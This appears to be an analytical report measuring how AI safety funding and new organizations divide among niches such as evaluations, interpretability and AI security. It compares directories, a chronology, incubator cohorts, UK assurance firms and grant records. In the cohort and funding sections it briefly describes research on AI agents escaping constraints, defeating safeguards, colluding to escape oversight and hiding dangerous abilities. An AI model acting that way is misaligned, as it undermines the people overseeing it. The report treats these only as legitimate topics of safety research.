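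Sean, the Leverhulme Centre researcher who thought the centre's staff figure was too high, also questioned why Google DeepMind was on the lists when other leading companies with safety or governance teams were not. Sean thought McAleese should include either all of them or none. McAleese promised to add more of the companies to the non-technical list. In the current tables, Google DeepMind and OpenAI appear on both lists, Anthropic and Meta appear only on the technical one, and xAI is on neither.

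The choice affects both the niche totals and the count by founding year. Anthropic's 40 FTEs all count towards 2021, even if the company hired most of them later. McAleese listed Meta's superintelligence alignment and safety team as a separate organization founded in 2025, but did not list any Google DeepMind team separately.

Another reader thought the growth curves were beginning to level off in 2025. McAleese answered that it was only September, so the list could not yet include every organization that would open that year. Five organizations in about nine months is a rate of six or seven a year, less than half of the 15 in 2024. Very new groups are also hard to find, and some may not have a website yet. The 2025 figures are too incomplete to show whether founding slowed or founders moved to different niches.

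Another reader believed that dozens of organizations doing at least some safety work were missing. McAleese had not come across the ones this reader named and said they would be added to the list. If the missing organizations are mostly small, they would affect the count of organizations more than the count of staff. For example, if McAleese missed 30 new organizations averaging 3.5 FTEs, and none of them works on evaluations, interpretability or AI security, those three categories would fall from 47% to 23% of new organizations, but only from 75% to 53% of their staff.

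The post's figures for non-technical organizations also differ, with 49 organizations and 500 FTEs in the text but 45 organizations and 489 FTEs in the table. McAleese reported growth of about 30% a year, although a straight line fitted the data well, and linear growth does not have a constant percentage rate. As further evidence of growth, McAleese cited an increase in the number of researchers using the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar, from 45 in 2022 to more than 300.

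Of the 45 organizations in the non-technical table, 20 were founded from 2023 to 2025, and they have 195 FTEs in total. The largest is the European AI Office, with 50. The table lists the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation under governance, although it tests AI systems. The UK institute appears in both the technical and non-technical tables. Counting it once, the two tables contain 49 organizations founded in those three years, with 438 FTEs.

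The following table shows how the shares of staff in evaluations and interpretability change under different assumptions. The row with newer figures uses staff estimates of 100 for the UK institute, 30 for METR, 35 for Apollo and 40 for Goodfire. It leaves every other estimate at its 2025 level, which probably overstates the updated organizations' share of staff.

| Staff included | Evaluations | Interpretability |
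|---|---|---|
| McAleese's 30 new technical organizations | 41% | 27% |
| Without the UK institute | 26% | 34% |
| With 100 staff at the UK institute | 51% | 22% |
| Without Goodfire | 47% | 17% |
| With newer figures for the four largest organizations | 52% | 24% |
| With 30 hypothetical small organizations in other niches | 29% | 19% |
| With the new non-technical organizations | 23% | 15% |

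## Founding records, incubator cohorts and commercial firms

McAleese's list has one row per organization, with the founding year in a column, while a chronology has one row per dated event, such as a founding, grant, paper or closure. One public chronology of AI safety has 323 events from 2005 to June 2026. Each row gives the year, the person or organization involved, the research direction, the type of event, a primary source and the compiler's confidence in the entry.

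The chronology has 24 foundings in 2024, more than in any other year, and 7 in 2025. Its compiler describes the 2024 groups as a wave of specialists with one to five people each, in interpretability, AI security and chain-of-thought monitoring. (Chain-of-thought monitoring means checking the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, in case it reveals bad intentions.)

By McAleese's estimates, that size range fits most of these groups but not Goodfire or Transluce, although the chronology names both as examples.

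The chronology lists six interpretability groups in this wave. If all of them opened in 2024, they make up a quarter of the groups founded that year. In McAleese's technical table, 6 of the 15 organizations from 2024 (40%) work on interpretability. The chronology's share is lower because it also includes new groups outside technical research, such as the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative.

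### Why foundings seem to fall in 2025

The chronology's compiler warns that the number of events reflects how much was recorded, not how much happened. For the early years, the chronology relies mostly on retrospective accounts of the field. For recent years, the compiler went through primary sources several times and added far more detail, and also took new organizations from McAleese's list, which ends in September 2025.

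The figures for 2026 show how strong this effect is. The chronology lists 31 foundings from the start of 2024 to June 2026, with 24 in 2024, 7 in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. It is very unlikely that people suddenly stopped founding AI safety organizations, so the zero must come mainly from how the compiler collected the data. The 2025 figure is unreliable for the same reason. If founders had also opened 24 organizations in 2025 and the chronology had recorded only about three in ten of them, it would show the same fall.

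*AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), an essay by the founder of an AI safety organization, lists six venture-backed AI security start-ups that launched that year: AISLE, Theorem, Virtue AI, Lucid Computing, TamperSec and Ulyssean. Only Virtue AI is among the newer AI security groups in McAleese's table. But a company can launch well after it is founded. TamperSec's founder, for example, had been working on the company full time since September 2024. The essay therefore shows that the lists have gaps, but not whether more organizations opened in 2025 than in 2024.

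Records of closures are even patchier. The chronology lists only three in more than twenty years: the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI's Superalignment team and the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker that collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. All three were well known, but a two-person group that runs out of money rarely announces it. Subtracting recorded closures from recorded foundings would therefore exaggerate the field's growth.

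The choice of founding date can also change the result. The chronology dates METR to 2022, when it began as a project called ARC Evals, while McAleese uses 2023. Moving METR out of the 2023–2025 group would cut evaluations from 41% to 33% of the new technical staff and raise interpretability from 27% to 31%, removing most of the gap between the two niches.

### A cohort of eleven organizations

Incubators, which help people start organizations, offer a different sample because they usually announce a whole cohort at once, including groups too small or too new for most directories.

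Catalyze Impact presented 11 organizations from a pilot programme that it ran in London in the winter of 2024/25. Their own descriptions give enough detail to assign each one a main niche:

| Organization | Main aim | Main niche |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor Research | Test how AI agents behave over days or weeks | Evaluations |
| Wiser Human | Find out which safeguards hold when a model tries to get around them | AI control |
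| Luthien | Turn AI control research into tools that companies can use | AI control |
| TamperSec | Protect AI hardware from physical tampering | AI security |
| An unnamed company "in stealth" | Build AI agents and tools that speed up safety research | Automated safety research |
| Lyra Research | Get existing models to do safety research | Automated safety research |
| Aintelope | Simulate brain-like mechanisms that could make AI cooperative | Brain-inspired alignment |
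| Netholabs | Record the brain activity of mice, as a step towards emulating whole brains | Brain emulation |
| Live Theory | Develop research methods and theories that adapt to their context | Research methodology |
| More Light | Protect insiders who speak up about AI companies | Governance |
| AI Leadership Collective | Help employees of AI companies introduce safety practices | Governance |

Only one of the 11 (9%) mainly does evaluations, and none mainly does red-teaming or interpretability. If AI security is again counted as a proxy for red-teaming, the combined share rises to 2 of 11 (18%), compared with 47% of McAleese's 30 new technical organizations. Excluding the two governance groups makes the comparison fairer and raises the share to 2 of 9 (22%).

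Anchor Research is easy to classify. Its founder, Diogo Cruz, noticed that an AI agent might pass every short safety test and then drift from its goals or escape its constraints during a long run. Anchor planned to run agents for days or weeks and publish a testing framework that anyone could use.

Wiser Human is harder to classify. It aimed to map the limits of AI control, but its methods included "control evaluations", which test whether a model can defeat the safeguards around it, and honeypots, situations designed to induce a model to misbehave. If an organization could have more than one label, Wiser Human would count under both control and evaluations, bringing evaluations to 2 of 11.

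A looser rule would count any organization that planned to test AI systems or build tools for doing so. That would add four more:

- Luthien planned automated frameworks for stress-testing AI systems.
- Aintelope wanted to benchmark simulated agents on behaviour such as safe exploration.
- Lyra Research expected to automate the creation of evals.
- The unnamed company was about to try out its platform on automated evaluations and interpretability research.

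The total would then be 6 of 11, or 55%. The same descriptions can support any figure from 9% to 55%, depending on whether evaluations must be an organization's main purpose or only one of its activities.

A keyword search would also falsely match TamperSec. The company planned "internal and external red-teaming" of its own product, a secure box that fits around AI hardware and deletes a secret key if anyone tampers with it. That is a normal security test of a device rather than an attempt to make an AI system fail.

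Interpretability appears only as work to automate. Besides the unnamed company's trials, Lyra wanted its agents to train sparse autoencoders, a standard interpretability tool that separates a model's internal activity into recognizable parts, whenever a new model came out. Lyra called this kind of work low-hanging fruit. Standard methods make a niche easier both to automate and for new groups to enter.

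Ten of the 11 organizations stated how much funding they wanted, and the upper ends of their requests total about $5.8 million. Anchor asked for $50,000 to $200,000, so evaluations account for at most about 3% of the total. TamperSec accounts for about a third, with $1.5 million for engineering and $500,000 for a project on sharing security assessment results. These are requests, not money received, and hardware is expensive to develop. Seven of the organizations named a single founder, so the whole cohort would have added little to a count of staff.

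Four of the 11 organizations, including Anchor, gave no public website. A directory compiled from websites would therefore have missed Anchor, the only organization in the cohort that clearly belonged under evaluations.

### How incubators shape their cohorts

The cohort is complete but not a random sample of founders. In *AI safety incubation program applications open*, Catalyze Impact invited applications from people who wanted to start technical AI safety research organizations. Applicants needed a preliminary plan or a willingness to join someone who had one. In the online first phase, participants worked on joint projects to test whether they could found an organization together. Catalyze Impact then decided which teams were ready for a second phase in London.

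Each step could change the mix of niches. People whose work needs a laboratory or a large computing budget might not apply, and a founder who could not spend January in London would have to drop out. The incubator was not strict about subject, since the cohort included More Light and the AI Leadership Collective, neither of which does technical research. Separating what founders wanted to work on from what the incubator preferred would also require knowing the rejected applicants' niches.

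Incubator cohorts also miss organizations that start in other ways, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, which have most of the evaluation staff in McAleese's table. Founders who already have colleagues, funding and a research agenda need an incubator less. A cohort can therefore include almost no evaluators while evaluations are growing quickly elsewhere.

*AI safety undervalues founders* credits another incubator, Halcyon Futures, with helping to launch Goodfire and Transluce, the two largest of the new interpretability organizations in McAleese's table, along with Lucid Computing and several others. Anyone who looked only at Catalyze would miss both and conclude that interpretability attracted no founders.

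Seldon Labs, a for-profit accelerator in San Francisco, selects start-ups that work on AI security and assurance (checking that AI systems are trustworthy and showing this to others). Its first batch, which included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs, raised more than $10 million in total and won contracts with developers including xAI and Anthropic. Because Seldon recruits for security, a high share of security companies in its batches would be weak evidence of what founders in general prefer.

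Seldon Lab's second batch ran in early 2026, after the period this report covers. According to the lab, the six teams worked on automated cyber defence, AI control and observability (tracking what an AI system does while it is in use). One of them, Luthien, had already been through Catalyze's programme. TamperSec also took part in two programmes, Catalyze's and one run by the investor Entrepreneur First. Adding cohorts together without checking the names would count both organizations twice.

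In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) announced a London cohort at Entrepreneur First for "defensive acceleration", or building technology that protects people from major threats. These threats included pandemics, cybercrime and nuclear war as well as powerful AI, so not every company from the programme would belong on a list of AI safety organizations. Participants received living expenses for 12 weeks. Entrepreneur First could then invest $125,000 for 8% of a company, plus another $125,000 on terms to be settled later.

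Investors need companies that might become valuable, so they favour hardware, security software and testing tools over agent foundations, which has no obvious product. This commercial pressure continues after companies are selected. Esben Kran, a co-founder of Seldon, said that the accelerator had supported changes of direction "into more viable business models" in its first batch. Seldon also listed companies drifting away from safety-critical problems as one of the main ways its second batch could fail, and expected that this would leave it with competent teams building tools in areas close to AI security. Investors may therefore influence a company's niche at the end of an accelerator as much as its founders do.

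### Adding commercial testing firms

Lists of AI safety organizations mostly leave out companies that test AI systems for customers but aren't particularly concerned about human extinction. Including these companies makes the totals much larger.

The most detailed count comes from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms in the UK supplied AI assurance. They fall into four groups:

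| Type of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| Specialists in AI assurance | 84 |
| AI developers that also supply assurance | 225 |
| Diversified firms | 182 |
| In-house adopters | 33 |

The 524 firms employed an estimated 12,572 people. McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked in AI safety worldwide, including policy and advocacy. *AI safety undervalues founders* mentions about 150 organizations promoting AI safety, so adding just the 84 specialist firms in one country would increase that count by more than half.

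The overlap with the safety lists is probably small. DSIT left out nonprofits, universities and research organizations because they do not sell commercial services. METR would therefore not qualify even if it were based in Britain. Counting the organizations that test AI systems in Britain would require combining both kinds of list.

The following calculation adds DSIT's firms to the 69 organizations in McAleese's technical table and treats all of them as evaluators:

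| Organizations included | Total | Evaluations | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's technical table | 69 | 3 (4%) | 10 (14%) |
| With the 84 British specialists | 153 | 87 (57%) | 10 (7%) |
| With all 524 British suppliers | 593 | 527 (89%) | 10 (2%) |

These evaluation shares are upper limits, since much of what the firms sell is not testing. DSIT divided their products into two groups. The first is consulting, advice, training and procedures that help a customer plan how to check its AI systems, and the second is technical tools for assessing the systems themselves. A company that writes a bank's AI policy belongs in the first group and does no evaluations in METR's sense.

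The firms also deal with different risks. DSIT gives bias, loss of privacy and job losses as examples of harms AI can cause. Most buyers want assurance mainly to protect their reputation, and the specialists' main customers include financial services and pharmaceutical companies. In a survey of British business leaders, 94% were familiar with performance testing, but only 35% with red-teaming. Checking whether a recruitment tool discriminates against women is useful, but it would not show whether an advanced model could sabotage its developer.

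DSIT counted 84 specialist firms, up from 17 in a 2023 government study, and took the increase as a sign that the market had grown significantly. But some of the 67 additional firms may be older companies that moved into assurance, and others may have existed in 2023 without appearing in the earlier study, which covered the AI sector as a whole. If all 67 were new evaluators, adding them to McAleese's 30 new technical organizations would raise the evaluation share from 10% to 72%.

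The UK government's later *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* makes the estimate sound firmer than it is by referring to "over 524 companies", as if 524 were a minimum. Scaling the figure up to other countries would also be unwise because, by DSIT's comparison, Britain's assurance market is larger relative to its economic activity than those of the United States, Germany and France.

### Why independent eval start-ups struggle

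Many firms sell assurance, but start-ups that specialize in evals rarely last, according to Liao's *Why eval startups fail* (2025). Liao was writing about businesses that try to identify the best AI models and sell that knowledge to software developers. Founders had tried this in every wave of generative AI, but Liao had not seen any succeed "outside the safety evals niche".

The first of Liao's three reasons is that people who can design good evals can earn more elsewhere. Evals require high-quality data, and so does post-training, in which developers refine a model after its initial training. Post-training needs far more data and can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more, whereas an eval company can earn only what its customers will pay for a test. Liao cited three researchers who had evaluated agents at the research group Epoch AI and left to found a start-up that makes post-training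 tools.

The second reason is a shortage of customers. A buyer has to know enough to build software on an AI model but not enough to test models without help, and Liao thought hardly anyone fits this description. Developers who understand what a ten-point improvement on a mathematics benchmark means can usually run the benchmark themselves, and the rest want a finished product instead of a score.

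Third, large AI developers have a strong incentive to raise their scores on any well-known eval, which can make it useless as a measure. Some methods, such as training on more varied data, are harmless, but Liao wrote that Meta had trained its first Llama model on test data. Liao also accused large developers of hiring away eval companies' staff and offering free computing power in return for better results.

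Liao's argument is based on experience of the industry, not on a count of companies that opened and closed. It also concerns companies that rank models for developers, a narrower business than the one DSIT measured. A bank that buys an audit to reassure its regulator is not choosing between models, and it may be glad to pay an outsider because the regulator would put less trust in assurances from the bank's own staff. The existence of 84 specialist assurance firms is therefore consistent with a lack of successful model-ranking companies.

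Safety is probably an exception largely because of who pays. METR relies on donations and the UK institute on public money, so neither has to find thousands of developers who will buy test results. Donors and governments can also value an independent test that the tested company would rather not buy. Liao's other two reasons still apply, since AI companies can outbid a nonprofit for its researchers, and safety evaluators depend on those companies for access to models.

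If Liao is right, evaluators will tend to be few and to depend on a small group of large funders. McAleese's table lists three evaluators, which fits this pattern, but the small number could also reflect survivorship bias if many other evaluation companies had opened and failed.

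## Grant databases sorted by topic

If evaluators depend on a few large funders, as Liao's argument suggests, the funders' records should show how much money the niche receives. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It publishes a database of its grants, and in October 2024 Thomas Barnes spent a few hours sorting the AI grants by topic. According to Barnes's *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024), 68% of that year's technical safety money had gone to evaluations and benchmarking. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems.)

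### How Barnes sorted the grants

Barnes downloaded the database, kept the grants under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and set the policy grants aside. Barnes then labelled each remaining grant with a focus area, such as evaluations, interpretability or field-building (which includes training programmes and other support for the field as a whole), or with "multiple" or "other". Barnes usually chose the label from the grant's name alone and warned that the labels definitely contained errors.

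The technical grants for 2024 came to $28 million. Evaluations and benchmarking took about $19 million, and everything else, from interpretability to forecasting, shared the other $9 million. Barnes compared this second amount with earlier years:

| Year | Technical grants, excluding evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million |

The projection is a fifth higher than the $9 million already in the database, so Barnes probably just scaled the ten-month total up to twelve months. On these figures, technical funding outside evaluations fell by 83% in two years.

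Barnes also divided the grants into "direct" work, which aims to make AI systems safer today, and "investment", which helps later through trained people or better information. Most of the money went to investment, but that result depends almost entirely on Barnes's choice to count evaluations as investment, because evaluations alone received more than half of the money.

Barnes worried that evaluations would show when dangerous systems had arrived without stopping anyone from building them or prompting anyone to act. An Open Philanthropy staff member agreed with most of Barnes's analysis, but thought that showing people what a model can do and how fast models are improving can persuade them to put more effort into safeguards. Open Philanthropy reported in 2025 that the US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the benchmarks it had funded. That is good evidence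 of demand for the results, but weaker evidence that they lead to safeguards.

### Testing the 68%

Most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals. *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) invited applications in November 2023 for benchmarks that measure how close AI agents are to performing consequential real-world tasks. Academics, nonprofits, independent researchers and companies with a suitable project could apply. The 68% therefore reflects one decision about what to ask for and is a poor guide to the funder's usual preferences. Similarly, $30 million of general support for OpenAI made up 69% of Open Philanthropy's technical safety money in 2017, based on the figures in the chronology of 323 events.

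Barnes's total of $28 million was also an underestimate. The staff member pointed out that two months of the year remained and that some approved grants were not yet on the website, so the total was not directly comparable with those for 2022 or 2023.

The following March, Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) put its 2024 commitments to technical safety research at roughly $50 million, of which roughly $25 million went to benchmarks for agents. A year later, *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) gave a slightly lower technical total for 2024, and *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) gave a much larger total that included security and field-building.

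| Total for 2024 | Amount | Evaluations' share |
|---|---|---|
| Technical grants in the database by October | $28 million | 68% |
| Technical safety research, as reported in 2025 | about $50 million | 50% |
| Technical safety, as reported in 2026 | $46 million | 54% |
| Technical safety, security and field-building | $168 million | 15% |

The last three rows include only the $25 million for agent benchmarks, so their figures are too low if the funder paid for other kinds of evaluation.

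Barnes's share may have been high because the database covered benchmark grants more fully than other grants. By October it held about three quarters of the year's benchmark money ($19 million of $25 million) but little more than a third of the rest ($9 million of $25 million). The benchmark call had been open since the previous November, so its grants may have reached the database sooner.

The decline in other technical grants also looks smaller. If they came to $25 million in 2024, they were 60% below Barnes's figure for 2022 instead of 83%. Even this comparison is rough, because the two figures may not cover the same grants. Berger warned that the database gave an "increasingly inaccurate picture" of the funder's work because it generally left out grants recommended to donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors accounted for about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed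 in 2024, across all its causes.

The peak year is uncertain too. Barnes found a peak in 2022, but in the chronology the peak is in 2021, at $81.7 million. The chronology's totals for the funder come from a website that aggregates donations for the years up to 2023 and from the grants database for 2024, so the change of source may explain part of the apparent drop in 2024.

Barnes's filter excluded some relevant grants. One of Barnes's readers noted that Open Philanthropy files much of its support for training under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". That category includes a grant of about $2.3 million for ERA, which runs research fellowships on reducing risks from AI. Adding one grant of that size to Barnes's total would lower the evaluation share from 68% to 63%.

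Others have since applied the percentage to the wrong total. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* puts the funder's 2024 AI safety spending at about $50 million, with 68% going to evaluations and benchmarking. That would be $34 million, well above the $25 million the funder reported for agent benchmarks.

Some of the benchmark money may also not belong under AI safety. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* objected that at least two grants went to professors developing AI agents. One was $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a software engineering benchmark under Karthik Narasimhan, whose stated goal is to build intelligent agents. A good benchmark can warn the public about what agents can do, but developers can also use it to make agents more capable. Someone who considers this grant capabilities research would subtract it from both the evaluations and AI safety totals.

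### A shortage of grantmakers

One call for proposals could dominate a year's grants partly because very few people were making technical grants. Ajeya Cotra, who began making them in November 2022, had been the only person at Open Philanthropy whose main job was to fund technical safety research.

Peter Favaloro, another of its grantmakers, replied to a forum post that complained of "surprisingly little" support for technical safety. He agreed that a lack of grantmaking capacity had held the funder back, partly because it had difficulty hiring technical grantmakers. But he said that when the funder looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. He was setting up a new team and expected to publish an open call within months.

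Berger later gave a similar account, including a failed search for a senior outside hire. Another reason, according to Berger, was that the funder had been disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants and had been slow to notice that better AI models were making such research more useful. Berger concluded that the funder had spent too slowly in 2024.

The fall in non-evaluation grants could mean either that the funder had lost interest in interpretability or that its one busy grantmaker was working through a pile of benchmark proposals. Favaloro's and Berger's explanations come from inside the organization, but the increase in spending after the new team arrived supports them.

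### What the 2025 call changed

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. It listed 21 research areas in five clusters. The funder marked its favourites and the areas where it would set a high bar:

| Cluster | Research areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
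| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 8 | 3 |

Adversarial machine learning is close to red-teaming, and model transparency is mostly interpretability. Together these two clusters contain 12 of the 21 areas (57%) and 5 of the 8 favourites.

Interpretability has the most areas, but the funder had only one favourite in that cluster, which was applying knowledge of a model's internals to realistic tasks. The funder noted that such applications had been limited and that interpretability had rarely outperformed methods that ignore a model's internals. It also wanted researchers to look beyond sparse autoencoders, the most widely studied tool in the niche. Counting areas would therefore exaggerate the funder's enthusiasm for interpretability.

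Evaluations appear in several clusters. One favourite area was "control evaluations", which test whether AI systems could work together to escape human oversight. Another was tests of whether a model can hide dangerous abilities. The funder had also just opened a separate call for better capability evaluations, the kind of work that dominated 2024, so measuring interest in evaluations by the 21 areas alone would miss that call.

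The list showed the funder's priorities, not the grants it had awarded. The funder said that the areas leaned towards subjects its own reviewers knew well, and that it expected to fund some projects outside them. According to Coefficient Giving, the call was one reason technical safety giving more than tripled in 2025, to $157 million. The money went into more than 200 grants, but the letter does not break them down by research area.

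The new total makes 2024 a bad basis for describing later years, even without a breakdown. If the funder had again spent $25 million on agent benchmarks in 2025, the benchmarks' share of its spending would have fallen from about half to 16%. Keeping the share at half would have required about $79 million.

### A different total for evaluations

The chronology of AI safety gives a very different breakdown of funding. Its compiler collected 79 itemized grants from all years, worth $763.6 million, and labelled most of them by research direction. Evaluations received $96.7 million, or 13% of the total, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Interpretability received only $1.04 million, or about 0.1%.

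Here is where the evaluation money came from:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Canada's AI safety institute | $36.5 million |
| Australia's AI safety institute | $19.7 million |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10.0 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10.0 million |
| EU AI Office | $9.8 million |
| AI Safety Fund | $9.2 million |
| Open Philanthropy | $1.5 million |

(Schmidt Sciences is a foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and the AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.)

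Governments account for 79% of this money. The Canadian and Australian amounts are announced programme budgets, covering five and four years respectively, and not payments to named evaluators. Spread evenly over those years, they come to about $12 million a year between them, or half of what Open Philanthropy committed to agent benchmarks in 2024. (Its grants often cover two years, so the annual difference is smaller than that.)

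The $1.5 million for Open Philanthropy is far too low. Barnes's share implies about $19 million for 2024 alone, and a few individual grants from the benchmark call are enough to show the problem:

- The Center for Open Science received $1.7 million to test how well language models can evaluate, replicate and conduct research, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Open Science LLM Research Benchmark*.
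- Algorithmic Research Group received $1,052,500 to measure whether agents can speed up AI research, according to Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group*.
- A group at Cambridge received $517,693 for a data science benchmark, according to Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge in America Data Science Benchmark*.

With the Princeton grant, these come to $4.3 million, almost three times the chronology's figure for all years.

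The gap arises mainly because the chronology records Open Philanthropy's grants in two ways, as itemized grants totaling $176.8 million and as annual totals that add up to about $304.5 million. The compiler rightly avoids adding the two, since that would count many grants twice. But the annual totals aren't broken down by research direction, so any grant that appears only there is missing from the count by niche. For 2024, the chronology has the same $28 million total as Barnes, but the compiler mentions only about $3.8 million in itemized grants, to three organizations. Most of the benchmark grants are evidently included in the total but not itemized.

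Giving a whole programme one label can also misclassify some of its grants. The chronology lists Schmidt Sciences' $10 million programme as a single entry under evaluations. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of funders, counts 27 grants from that programme, which may not all fund the same kind of work.

The label for the UK's AI Security Institute has the largest effect on the totals by direction. The chronology lists about $159 million for the institute, including £100 million for the government taskforce from which it grew, and classifies the taskforce as field-building. This helps make field-building the largest direction, at $326.1 million. Moving the taskforce's £100 million (about $125 million at the chronology's exchange rate) to evaluations would raise evaluations' share of all itemized money from 13% to 29% and lower field-building's from 43% to 26%.

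McAleese classified UK AISI under evaluations, but not all of its money goes to them. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which launched with more than £15 million to fund alignment research. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* describes the project's agenda as surprisingly theoretical and broad, with subjects such as game theory and cognitive science. A more accurate count would split the institute's budget among niches, but that requires knowing how much it spends on each.

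The interpretability total is so small that a single missing grant would change it noticeably. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work* describes one grant of $737,000, equal to 71% of the chronology's interpretability total. General support for a laboratory that studies interpretability among other things would not appear under the niche.

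The chronology's compiler concluded that interpretability attracts about 37 times as many papers as its grants would predict. That ratio is based on only $1.04 million of interpretability grants, so another $10 million would cut it to between 3 and 4. Interpretability may well still have more papers than its grants would predict, but the figure is as high as 37 mostly because the compiler could label so few grants.

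### Lists from other funders

Other funders' lists are less useful for comparing niches, mostly because their categories are too broad or their programmes too narrow. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* covers 89 organizations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker backed mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended for support that year. It assigns 86% of roughly $34 million to AI, based on each organization's website, but it puts evaluators, interpretability groups and campaigns to restrict AI in that single category. A reader would have to relabel the recipients to find any niche's share.

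The AI Safety Fund has the opposite limitation, because its rounds were for evaluations of biological, cyber and agent risks. A high share of evaluations among its grants therefore mainly reflects what the fund requested. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects by title, which makes them easy to sort. For example, the University of Illinois is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer, and SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. The University of Toronto's project, on how penalties could regulate groups of AI agents, is an exception.

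*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* does not sort grants by niche, but it estimates that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, including governance, out of about $550 million from all the funders it lists. Some of the money is counted more than once because funders give to each other, and Coefficient also makes grants that it does not publish. Still, a niche that Coefficient neglects would probably look neglected in the totals whatever the smaller funders did.

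The digest also shows why the number of grants is a poor measure of their value. Coefficient Giving made 226 grants in 2025, and Manifund, an open platform where individual grantmakers choose projects, made 234. Manifund's grants totaled only $6 million and averaged about $26,000, while Coefficient's averaged about $1.8 million. Counting grants would give a topic popular on Manifund the same weight as one that received nearly 70 times as much money from Coefficient.

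### Why grants do not convert into organizations

In 2024, funding and new organizations were concentrated in different niches. Evaluations received about half of Open Philanthropy's funding for technical AI safety. None of the three evaluation organizations in McAleese's table was founded that year, while six of the seven new interpretability organizations were.

The recipients of the benchmark grants help explain this. Princeton and Cambridge are universities, and the Center for Open Science is an established nonprofit that works on research practices in general. Algorithmic Research Group had already received support from Open Philanthropy in 2023. These four grants paid for new evaluations without creating a new evaluation organization. A directory of AI safety groups could reasonably leave out most of the recipients.

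The 2025 call was open to new organizations but had stricter standards for them than for other applicants. It also offered money for computing costs, single projects, new university laboratories and existing nonprofits. A $500,000 grant could pay for any of these, so even a perfect breakdown by topic would not show how many organizations opened.

**General support.** Large grants to organizations that do several kinds of work are the hardest to label. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, received $28,675,000 over three years for its technical team, a fellowship programme, a governance team and related costs, according to the copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. That is slightly more than all the technical grants Barnes found for 2024. Assigning the whole sum to one niche would distort a year's figures, while labelling it "multiple" would hide whatever FAR.AI spends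 on evaluations or interpretability. FAR.AI would also appear in at least two other funders' lists, because *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters.

A single grant to a new organization can have an even larger effect. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving. The grant is larger than the funder's technical safety total for 2025, but it adds only one organization to a count.

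Regranting, in which one funder pays through another, causes the same double counting as fiscal sponsorship. For example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. The chronology has no separate column for recipients, so readers can trace money from funder to research direction but not reliably from funder to organization.

**Venture capital.** Investors have put large sums into some of the new companies. The chronology keeps this money separate from grants because investors expect a return:

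| Company | Investment | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | $108.5 million | AI security |
| HiddenLayer | $50 million | AI security |
| Goodfire | $50 million | Interpretability |
| Gray Swan | $40 million | AI security |
| Lakera | $20 million | AI security |

AI security received 81% of this $268.5 million and interpretability 19%. None of it went to a company that mainly does evaluations, although Gray Swan's tools for assessing models overlap with that work. Goodfire's $50 million is 48 times the chronology's total for interpretability grants. If the compiler had included all five investments when comparing papers with money, the ratio of 37 for interpretability would have fallen to roughly 1.

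The amount invested in a company is also an imprecise measure of its safety work. Goodfire also does scientific research, and security companies protect against ordinary attacks as well as extreme risks. Palo Alto Networks has since bought Protect AI for $634.5 million, so a list of independent organizations would now omit Protect AI, even though it had raised more than the chronology's total for evaluation grants.

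## Counting papers and agendas instead of organizations

The benchmark grants to Princeton and Cambridge paid for evaluations without adding an organization to any directory. A count of papers and blog posts can include this work. It shows which topics people were writing about while new organizations were opening, but not how many opened.

### The yearly shallow reviews

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the most detailed survey of this kind and the third in a yearly series that began in 2023. Its authors call it shallow because they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry, up from about one in the 2024 edition.

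The reviews list research agendas instead of organizations. Some agendas are tightly organized, such as Anthropic's effort to trace the circuits inside its models. Others have no leaders, such as "iterative alignment", the reviews' name for improving a model by repeatedly adjusting what it produces. Most AI companies do this.

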